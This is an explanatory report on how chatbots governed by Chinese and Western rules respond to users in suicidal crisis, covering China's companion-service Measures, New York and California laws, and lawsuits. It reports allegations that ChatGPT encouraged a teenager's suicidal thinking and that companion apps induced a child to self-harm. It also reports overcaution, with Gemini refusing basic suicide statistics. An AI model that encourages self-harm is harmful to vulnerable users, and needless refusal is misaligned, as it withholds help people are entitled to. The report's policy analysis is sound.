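# How AI models built under Chinese and Western rules respond to mental health crises, and whether a universal baseline is defensible

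## What a crisis reply contains and where its norms come from

People now talk to chatbots about wanting to die. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to reply in ordinary language. Some of the best-known are made by American companies, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), and others by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. These companies answer to different laws, and the people who train and use their chatbots may have different ideas about what someone in despair needs to hear. People disagree about how much the replies should differ too, and whether any minimum standard should apply to every user everywhere.

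OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people active on ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. This rough figure covers one product in late 2025 and excludes people who only hint at such thoughts. OpenAI warned that these conversations are hard to detect because they are so rare, and that its estimate could change materially.

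### One message, two replies

Suppose a user writes that he lost his job in March, has been too afraid to tell his parents, and thinks they would be better off without him.

One chatbot says it is sorry he is in such pain, that thoughts like these are often a symptom of depression, and that depression is treatable. It gives him a crisis hotline number and urges him to see a doctor. Another says that hiding a lost job from one's family is lonely. It asks whether he could talk to his mother or a brother tonight, and offers to alert someone he named in advance.

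A reasonable developer could defend either. The first chatbot sends him to people with training, who will not be hurt or angry about the job. The second sends him to the people the World Health Organization (WHO) thinks should come first. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2018), a guide to setting up crisis lines, describes parents, siblings, friends and colleagues as the ideal source of regular contact and care, and says crisis lines matter most for those who lack them.

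American companies already do much of what the second chatbot does, so it would be misleading to label the first reply Western and the second Chinese. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic listed trusted friends and family, alongside helplines and professionals, as the support Claude should point users to. The second chatbot's offer to alert someone closely resembles the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

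### The choices inside a reply

Neither chatbot mentions methods, and few people would object to that. The wider practice of safe messaging, or speaking about suicide without raising the risk of imitation, grew out of research on news coverage. *Preventing suicide* (2023), WHO's guide for journalists, covers the evidence. More suicides often follow widely circulated stories of a death by suicide, which researchers call the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's novel. Stories of people who came through a suicidal crisis can have the opposite result, called the Papageno effect after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom others remind of alternatives to suicide at the last moment. WHO therefore tells journalists to leave out the method and place, never to present suicide as a solution or reduce it to one cause, and to say where readers can find help.

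A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so the evidence on contagion applies only by analogy. The ban on describing methods hardly depends on that evidence, because giving instructions to a person at risk is one of the clearest harms a chatbot could do. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse such requests. How far the ban should extend beyond instructions is less settled. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites a test in which Google's Gemini would not even say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year.

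A developer must also decide when to treat a message as a sign of danger, and the terms involved are easily confused. LifeLine International's *What Are Crisis Support Services* (2024) defines a crisis as a limited period of high distress in which a person has great difficulty coping. A crisis need not involve suicide. Suicidal ideation is narrower. Find-A-Code's *MB26.A Suicidal ideation* reproduces the definition in ICD-11, WHO's international classification of diseases: thoughts or ruminations about possibly ending one's life, ranging from the idea that one would be better off dead to elaborate plans. Intent means that the person means to act. Cleveland Clinic's *Suicidal Ideation (Suicidal Thoughts)* tells patients that having suicidal thoughts does not mean they are going to kill themselves, though the thoughts can be a warning sign.

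Taken literally, the man's message belongs near the mild end of that range. Clinicians would still take notice, because one psychological theory lists feeling like a burden among the causes of suicidal desire. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the strongest predictors are earlier attempts and earlier self-harm, and most chatbots have no information about either. Even clinicians with the full history predict suicide poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A low threshold produces many more false alarms than true ones, which is tolerable when the response is to show a hotline number but much less so when it is to call a user's father.

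OpenAI has tried to help ChatGPT recognize risk by looking at more than the latest message. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises. With such a note, ChatGPT can respond more cautiously to a request that would look harmless on its own.

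A crisis reply also contains a crisis framing, which is its account of what is wrong. The first chatbot treats the man's thoughts as a symptom, and the second treats them as loneliness inside a family. Others might have talked about unemployment or scolded him for failing in his duty to his parents. In its guide for journalists, WHO objects to discussing suicide as only a mental health or biomedical matter, because suicide has many causes. By that standard, both chatbots moved too fast, because each settled on an explanation after a line or two from the man, with no other information about him.

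Crisis hotlines offer support that is separate from both medicine and family. LifeLine International describes crisis support as non-clinical "befriending" that trained volunteers can provide and that complements treatment, so a chatbot that gives only a hotline number has not sent anyone to a psychiatrist. How the referral is made also matters. In what clinicians call a warm handoff, one provider connects the patient directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Whether a chatbot can do anything comparable is an open question.

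Alerting a contact sends information outside the conversation. In OpenAI's version, an adult user chooses the contact in advance, trained staff review the case, and the contact receives a brief notice with no transcript. For teenagers with linked accounts, the alert goes to a parent or guardian. One of the sharpest differences between the Chinese and Western rules is who should choose the contact.

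Finally, the chatbot can end the conversation or continue it. Saltz and Leibowicz reported in February 2026 that Google's published approach was to redirect a user at high risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Anthropic's written protocol on suicide risk commits Claude to remaining supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people. Clinical practice favors continuing. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be a harm, even when a phone number appears on the screen. The argument for ending the conversation is that safeguards can weaken as it grows longer, a problem OpenAI found in its own models. That argument is somewhat weaker since OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations.

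Clinicians have tried to turn some of this into a checklist. Four mental health professionals working with Santos and colleagues (2025), whose list Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce, settled on five behaviors:

- acknowledging the risk explicitly
- expressing empathy
- encouraging the person to seek help
- giving a specific resource
- inviting the person to go on talking

The first chatbot never invites the man to continue, and the second gives him no number to call, so both would lose marks. The list doesn't cover how to explain the man's distress or whether to alert anyone, and a developer who satisfied all five points would still have to make those two choices.

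### Where a norm enters

A model is first trained to predict text, and it can absorb norms from that text. If newspapers follow WHO's guide, their articles about suicide include a hotline number, and a model trained on them may learn to do the same. A model trained on stories in which relatives step in to help would learn a different habit. This is the most obvious way a culture could influence a model without anyone intending it. How much it matters is hard to establish, because later training changes what the model learned from the text.

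In that later stage, post-training, people state their preferences outright. OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. More than 170 clinicians, from a network whose members have practiced in 60 countries, helped by writing ideal replies, rating the replies of different models or advising more generally. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company defines "appropriate" partly from people's feedback and partly from its own ideas about Claude's character. Neither process produces a single professional verdict. OpenAI's experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and the company has to decide the remaining cases.

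The developer's written policy guides much of this work. OpenAI's policy is called the Model Spec, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the policy's chain of command, which covers instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. The version of October 29, 2026, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values. One is care, which includes "following relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For the man who lost his job, the reply depends on whether the relevant norms are his parents', his own, or an American clinician's. A written policy is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*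 (2026).

After a model is trained, whoever runs the product writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Two apps on the same model can therefore respond quite differently to the same distress. Anthropic puts guidance on sensitive conversations into Claude's system prompt, but leaves the prompt out when it tests how Claude handles suicide and self-harm, to see the model's underlying tendencies.

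The last layer is a classifier outside the model, usually a smaller model, that scans the conversation and triggers some action. In Claude's app, the action is a banner with crisis resources for the user's location. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the banner comes from this separate system, not from Claude. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against its safety training. For hotlines, its *Helping people when they need it most* says the company instead trained the model itself to refer users to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere.

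The layers explain why a downloaded model may behave differently from the same company's app. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can run it. The download includes what the model learned in training, but not the app's system prompt, classifier or banner, or any staff who review alerts. Whoever runs the model must replace these safeguards or do without them, and may also train the model further. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, offers a separate classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, but Saltz and Leibowicz note that outside developers decide whether to switch such protections on. A company that keeps its weights private may also limit a safeguard to one product. Trusted Contact works only on personal ChatGPT accounts, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for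 mental health crises*.

The app's filters may catch a dangerous reply, but they may also block a kind and useful one that the bare model would have given. A researcher who tests downloaded weights therefore learns mainly about training, while one who tests the app also sees the effects of the filters that the company or its regulator wanted. Outsiders have had little besides such tests to judge DeepSeek by. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy on suicide and self-harm from the company, the only Chinese developer in their comparison, though they worked mostly from English-language material and could have missed a Chinese document.

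### Culture and regime

A country's culture here means what its people expect of one another in distress, including whom to tell, what to be ashamed of and what suffering means. People within a country disagree about all of it. A regime is the set of laws, technical standards, regulators and courts that a developer answers to. A government can require something that most of its citizens dislike, and can change the requirement within a year. A Chinese-speaking student in Toronto may share her parents' expectations about family, but no Chinese regulator has any say over her care. A developer who follows a regime is obeying a government, while one who follows a culture is guessing what the user would want and can be wrong about that user.

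The same crisis response can reflect either a value or a practical or legal constraint. WHO notes that some crisis lines do not intervene even when a suicide is in progress, some for ideological reasons and others because they have no emergency service to call. Their conduct alone doesn't reveal which reason applies. Similarly, OpenAI's alert feature requires a trusted contact to be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. Because 19 is the age of majority in Korean law, the higher minimum is not evidence of how Koreans feel about confiding in young people.

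Companies' own preferences also shape crisis replies. In early 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all American firms subject to American law, with models trained on a great deal of English text, yet their stated approaches differed. Google's was to end the conversation at high risk, Anthropic's was to keep Claude supportive, and OpenAI's was to offer grounding exercises, which draw a person's attention back to their surroundings. When a Chinese model and an American one respond differently to the man who lost his job, the cause may simply be that the two companies made different product choices. Separating that from the effects of culture and law requires testing several models from each country, with prompts in more than one language.

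## What Chinese rules require

Chinese developers must follow two sets of rules that bear on suicide. The first covers any chatbot open to the public in China. It forbids harmful output but mostly lets the developer decide what a good reply is. The second, in force since July 2026, covers only companion services, which offer continuing emotional interaction. It requires the provider to contact someone when a user clearly says they intend to die.

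### Rules for every public chatbot

The general rules start with the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. The clause relevant to suicide prohibits "endangering the physical and mental health of others", as translated by China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media. Regulators removed the fines before the rules took effect in August 2023, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation faces suspension of its service.

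Nobody can test a chatbot against a clause that broad. Chinese regulators therefore put the general demand in a regulation and leave the tests to a technical committee, TC260, as Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. The committee published the first version of the tests, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard followed, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, which must pass the tests, were among the organizations that drafted the standard.

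The standard lists 31 safety risks. Developers sample each source of training data and must reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. Once the model is trained, at least 90% of its sampled replies must contain none of the risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal and unhealthy content, and must answer all others.

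The man described earlier, who had lost his job and thought his parents would be better off without him, did not invite illegal content, so the model should answer him. An open statement that he intends to kill himself is harder to classify, because a cautious developer could treat it as "obviously extreme" and refuse. The 90% threshold also guarantees little about any single risk, because it applies to all 31 combined. A model could fail every question about suicide and still pass if those questions made up less than a tenth of the sample.

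The tests may not have included any questions about suicide. In September 2025, China Media Project reviewed the sample test questions that accompany the standard. The section on physical and mental health dealt overwhelmingly with health disinformation, and no question concerned suicide. The group concluded that the government seemed more worried about social instability than about individuals' health. That is a reasonable inference from the sample, but developers can add their own questions, and all three Chinese chatbots the group tried still urged the user to seek help.

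It is less certain that the gap persists in the current standard. Both the 2024 document and the final standard were public by September 2025, and China Media Project did not specify which one its questions came from. The translators' notes offer a little more evidence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* and judged that this 2024 draft was mainly about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and bullying to criticism of its monopoly on power. Among the additions in the final version, the translators highlighted detail on personal data and copyright but did not mention self-harm. A major change on suicide is therefore unlikely, though the appendix on test methods could contain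 a few new questions.

### What a companion service must do

The rules for companion services are far more specific. The CAC published a draft on December 27, 2025, and issued the final Measures with four other departments on April 10, 2026. The Measures took effect on July 15. Singer and Sheehan trace them partly to China's long campaign against internet and gaming addiction and partly to lawsuits in the United States, especially one over a Florida teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI character.

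Article 13 of China's interim regulations on human-like AI interaction services sets graded duties for providers. They must watch for risks to users' safety while protecting their privacy. If a provider finds that a user has developed "extreme emotions", it must promptly produce soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to self-harm or die by suicide, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. These duties appear in both the English translation of the final text in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) and the complete Japanese translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

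The top level depends on stated intent, so suicidal ideation alone does not seem to reach it. The man's message, as written, would probably receive comfort and encouragement. If he added that he meant to act, the company would have to alert his emergency contact, who might be one of the parents he was afraid to tell. There is some doubt about the threshold because the translations differ. In the English, the user "clearly expresses an intention", while in the Japanese, a life-threatening situation is clearly apparent, which conduct as well as words might show.

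*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Han Kun, also paraphrases the duty more softly, telling companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact "when necessary". Neither translation contains that qualification. A company that followed the note would decide for itself when contact was necessary, which the Measures do not appear to allow.

A provider must send someone the same alert when it discovers that a user faces or has suffered a major loss of property, even if the user has not mentioned suicide. The draft had required this only for older users. The rule is probably aimed at fraud, since the draft also required providers to set up systems against telecom and online fraud, but a company may also have to tell a user's family about his debts.

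### What became of human takeover

The draft rules, given in full in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, would have required a human operator to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The final Article 13 contains no such requirement in either translation, though a company may still have a person take over. The regulators also removed human takeover from the list of things a company must cover in its safety assessment, which now refers to emergency response and "intervention management".

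The Measures include no explanation for the change. Geopolitechs interprets it as one of several concessions to practicality. Singer and Sheehan also cite a clinical objection from the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse.

The regulators also dropped the draft's references to professional help, a change that has drawn less attention. The draft required companies to prepare response templates and offer options for professional help. For older users, it also called for channels to psychological assistance or emergency rescue. The final text requires "encouragement to seek help" and "corresponding assistance", and never mentions a hotline, clinician or ambulance. The only outside person the company must involve is an emergency contact the user already knows, so a provider could arguably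 comply by telling the user to talk to a friend and then messaging that contact.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction that simulates a person | *Continuous* emotional interaction only |
| Signs of high risk | Preset soothing replies and options for professional help | Soothing content and encouragement to seek help |
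| Clear suicidal intent | Human takeover, and contact with guardian or emergency contact | Assistance, and contact with guardian or emergency contact |
| Major property loss | Alert to the emergency contact of an older user | Alert for a user of any age |
| Emergency contact details | Mandatory for minors and older users | Among the details providers request from users generally |
| Older users | No simulated relatives | Guidance and risk warnings; no ban on simulated relatives |
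| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other companion services under 14 |
| Minors' chat history | Guardian may have it deleted | No such power |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
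| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The row on emergency contacts matters most for adults. Article 12 requires providers to have users supply necessary information "such as users' age, guardians, or emergency contacts", and does not limit this to the young or old. Some lawyers may read it more narrowly. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, Xiamen University, 2026) proposes a new clause obliging minors, older people and people with mental health problems to name a contact when they register, which would be redundant if Article 12 already bound everyone. Under either reading, the Chinese rule differs from OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which an adult can leave switched off. The Measures contain no exception for a user whose contact is part of the problem, and do not specify how much of the conversation the contact may see.

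### Dependence, minors and data

Much of the text concerns attachment to the chatbot, which the regulators treat as a danger in itself. Article 8 forbids providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships. Under Article 10, a provider may not make replacing social interaction a goal of its service. It must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine, and must stop promptly when a user asks to leave. This last rule is meant to prevent manipulative attempts to keep people chatting, but it has no exception for emergencies. A companion chatbot that tries to keep a suicidal user talking after they ask to leave may be breaking the rule.

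The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025, and over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The final Measures ban virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18. Guardians can receive safety alerts, see general information about the child's use of the service and block particular characters. The draft also allowed guardians to have a child's chats deleted, but the final Measures do not. Geopolitechs had objected to that power because a companion might be a teenager's only outlet for stress.

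The change to the rules on training data also affects crisis care. Companies may now train on ordinary chats without separate consent, but they need it for sensitive personal information, which usually includes a person's mental state, according to 董 and 汪. Conversations about suicide probably fall into this category, so a developer that wants to train on them to improve its crisis replies would need each user's separate consent.

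### Assessments and fines

A provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when the service launches, when new technology changes it substantially, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The report must cover how the provider identifies users in extreme situations and how it intervenes. Officials review the reports every year and can inspect the provider on site. The Measures do not require anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders have no assured way to learn how many alerts a provider sends or how many are false alarms.

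Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan when a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and from 100,000 to 200,000 yuan when a violation endangers life or health and harm results. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) estimates the maximum at roughly $30,000. The penalties are substantial only compared with those in the draft, though Geopolitechs calls them substantial without that qualification. The money is trivial to a company the size of ByteDance. A large company would fear the other sanctions more. Regulators can halt new registrations or order a service to close, and app stores must refuse or remove companion apps that break the rules.

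### Suicide and politics in one article

Article 8 bans content that encourages, glorifies or implies suicide. This ban is second in a list of forbidden activities, after content that endangers national security, incites subversion, spreads "historical nihilism" (the official term for accounts of the past that undermine the Party's own) or runs counter to the core socialist values. The draft also had both bans in one article, but the suicide ban came fifth and the political item was shorter, with no mention of subversion or socialist values.

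Almost anyone would accept the ban on encouraging suicide, and this proximity is no argument against it. But the two items could conflict in a particular conversation. Suppose a user says that he wants to die because local officials demolished his house and nobody will hear his complaint. Article 13 requires the provider to soothe him. Article 8 forbids content that spreads rumors or "incites group antagonism", and the provider may not know whether his account is true. The easiest way to satisfy both is to comfort him about his feelings and avoid discussing the officials. If companies do this, their models will tend to present social hardship as a private emotional problem. This is a prediction based on the companies' incentives, and confirming it would require testing the models.

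The ban covers what a service generates, so a model is allowed to discuss suicide with a user who raises it. But a company worried that "implies" could be read broadly may prefer a filter that blocks the subject, even though Article 13 calls for a supportive reply.

### Which chatbots the Measures cover

Article 2 excludes customer service, knowledge Q&A, work assistants, education and research, provided that these involve no continuous emotional interaction. A general chatbot such as DeepSeek's is therefore outside the Measures while it answers questions and drafts emails, but its position is less clear when someone comes back every night to talk about being lonely. 段 and colleagues treat continuity as the dividing line between a single customer service exchange and long-term companionship. The Measures do not specify how many conversations make an interaction continuous.

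Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed a more technical test while the draft was open for revision. According to Singer and Sheehan, his test counts a dialogue as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria: the system actively recognizes emotion, the result affects its output, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". A general chatbot that notices despair and responds warmly would meet all three, so good crisis care could bring a company under the stricter rules. Regulators later added the word "continuous", which makes this less of a concern for a single conversation. TC260 called for submissions on a supporting standard, but in late July 2026 an official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute was still urging work on such standards, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI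 Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

A general chatbot not covered by the Measures must still follow the 2023 rules, but its provider has no duty under Article 13 to alert anyone. The Measures apply to services for the public within mainland China. Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to reach providers abroad, whereas the 2023 rules expressly do.

Some of China's largest companies responded by withdrawing features that the rules might affect. Tencent removed the companion feature from its Yuanbao chatbot on June 30. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw custom agents, which are named characters with fixed personalities that users could build, from their Doubao and Qwen chatbots. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance attributed Doubao's change to "product function adjustments". The feature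 went offline on July 15, the day the Measures took effect, which casts doubt on that explanation. Qwen's users lost their past conversations along with the agents, and some users protested.

Doubao gave its users until October 15 to move their data to Maoxiang, a sister app, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Other companion apps reported an influx of users and began to require proof of identity. Article 13 now applies more clearly to the people who moved, but it may not cover those who stayed and confide in the ordinary chatbot. Losing one of the withdrawn characters could distress a person who had relied on it for months, yet the only duty the Measures place on a provider that closes a service is to give notice.

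### Enforcement and criticism

The best-known interventions before July 2026 concerned sexual content more than suicide. MiniMax pulled its companion app Glow from several stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind another app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar and suggestive material that harmed minors, Sixth Tone reports. 董 and 汪 cite Chinese media reports of a graver problem, that chat apps of this kind, including Zhumengdao, had induced a ten-year-old girl to injure herself. Accounts from the first weeks of the new Measures describe companies withdrawing features and mention no fines. They are too early to show how provincial regulators will treat a company that fails to detect a suicidal user or alerts the wrong person.

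Chinese scholars have mostly welcomed the Measures but criticize the drafting. 董 and 汪 call "emotional interaction" vague, and would limit the rules to services whose main function or characteristic is a lasting emotional relationship. They also object that the final text does not define "provider". If a small company builds a companion app on another firm's model, both might count as providers, though only the app maker sees the user and holds the user's emergency contact. They would put the crisis duties on the app maker, and hold the model's supplier responsible for what happens in the app only if it knew, or should have known, of a dangerous use.

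Their most important criticism is that the Measures sort users by age alone. A healthy 70-year-old gets special protection, while a 30-year-old with severe depression gets none until the provider detects a crisis. Under China's Civil Code, by contrast, legal capacity depends on mental condition as well as age. 董 and 汪 propose that companies assess users before opening the most immersive features, much as a bank checks whether an investment suits a customer, and reassess them when their behavior changes. Users could contest the result, and companies could not use it for pricing or as a diagnosis.

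The proposal would identify some people earlier than Article 13 does now, but it would require companies to collect information about mental illness from people who may have come to a chatbot to avoid giving it to anyone. Under the proposal, the assessment should not in principle exclude anyone. But the draft clause would also require a company to get consent from a user's contact before offering the user emotional companionship, so the contact could exclude the user by refusing. Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview with Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, raises the same difficulty about the current Measures. Xin expects platforms to intervene, and thinks practice has yet to settle how to balance protecting users with respecting their autonomy.

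## What American and European law and company policy require

China put its crisis duties for companion services into one national text, which has no equivalent in the West. In the United States, individual states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and bereaved families have sued developers. The European Union and the United Kingdom rely mainly on broader laws that say little about how a chatbot should answer someone in despair. Companies therefore decide much of how chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude respond to a suicidal user, though they have sometimes made these decisions while a lawsuit was pending.

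### New York and California

New York legislated first, and its law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Companies that offer an AI companion must have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or self-harm. When a user expresses either, the companion must refer them to a crisis service such as the 988 line. The standard is "reasonable efforts", so a single missed message is not automatically a violation.

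AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines a companion narrowly, as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify. The law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general chatbot that discusses feelings only when the user brings them up has a good argument that the law doesn't apply.

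California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, defines companion chatbots by what they can do. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used *only* for customer service, productivity and similar purposes. People use ChatGPT for both work and company, so it does not fit that exemption easily. In *Adam's Law* (2026), an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong conclude that the definition probably captures some general chatbots. The Assembly's staff analysis, *SB 243* (California Legislature, 2025), is less clear, because it contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with companion products such as Replika but also reproduces the trade group TechNet's complaint that the bill still covered general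 models.

In both states, suicidal ideation is enough to require a referral, but neither law defines the term. The man who thinks his parents would be better off without him would meet the broad definition in WHO's classification of diseases, so a covered chatbot should give him a hotline. Neither law requires it to contact anyone, even if he says he intends to die. China's Measures don't mention a hotline, but they do require alerting someone once intent is clear.

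The states differ more on disclosure. New York requires an AI companion to tell every user that it is not human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. It also requires reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors.

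New York and California also differ on who can enforce their laws. In New York only the attorney general can, and penalties of up to $15,000 a day go to a suicide prevention fund. In California anyone injured by a violation may sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. TechNet argued that such lawsuits would punish companies for trivial glitches, such as a reminder that failed to appear on time. It wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer, as in New York.

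From July 1, 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will post the data online. Chinese providers also file safety reports, but nobody has to publish them.

### What legislators cut from SB 243

The referral count is what remains of a more useful reporting requirement. An early version of the law, described by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The second number would have been more revealing because it concerned the product's behavior. The final law still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they no longer have to report the measurements.

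Amendments on September 4, 2025, made most of the other cuts. They:

- replaced audits by independent third parties with companies' own reports
- dropped the three-hour reminders for adults, and for minors whose age the company doesn't know
- limited the general notice to chatbots that could pass for human
- exempted smart speakers and some bots in video games

The legislature also removed a ban on giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Haworth (2025), who heads Tech Oversight California, withdrew the group's support and objected in particular to the "actual knowledge" test for minors, which companies could avoid meeting by not finding out users' ages. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health* notes that the law does not explain how a company should determine a user's age.

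Lobbying accounts for much of this. A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children companions that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that several industry groups that had opposed both bills came to back SB 243 as the alternative, particularly after winning concessions. The governor's office was also involved in the amendments, according to two people briefed on the talks. Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced SB 243, said he wanted the strongest protections possible but needed a bill that the legislature would pass and the governor would sign. Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October and vetoed AB 1064.

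The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that several of the bill's requirements restricted speech, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025). The EFF accepted that the government probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide. But it argued that requiring a "protocol" on the subject regulates speech by its content, and that the word "protocol" is too vague for a company to know when it has done enough. The legislature kept the requirement but changed the protocol's purpose. In the version the EFF criticized, the protocol was for "addressing" suicidal ideation expressed by a user. In the final law, it must prevent the chatbot from producing suicide-related content, and it must include referral. A company could read the new wording as a reason to have its chatbot say less about suicide.

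### Lawsuits as a source of norms

A lawsuit can change how a company treats suicidal users even where no statute applies. A user's family may argue that the product was defective or the company negligent, and a jury may decide what a reasonable company would have done. Developers can't know that standard in advance, so they have reason to add safeguards that earlier plaintiffs said were missing.

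*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first of these cases to attract wide attention. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go forward and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, a ruling that might have ended the case before anyone examined how the product worked. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. By then Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

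In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility, and argued in its response that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

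Even if OpenAI's figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the chatbot was safe, because a chatbot can give out a hotline number a hundred times and still do harm in the messages between. The same problem weakens California's reporting rule, since a conversation like the one the Raines describe could add a hundred referrals to a company's annual total and make the company look diligent.

The clearest result of the Raine case so far is a statute rather than a judgment. California named its 2026 law on children and chatbots after Adam Raine, and the three legislators behind it told the public through the California Senate that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT". That is his family's allegation, and CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* still attributed it to his parents in August 2026, a year after the suit began.

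More suits have followed. In one, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Obeying the state laws won't necessarily protect a company from such claims, because SB 243's duties add to those in other laws. A chatbot that showed the required hotline number could still be found defective.

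### Adam's Law

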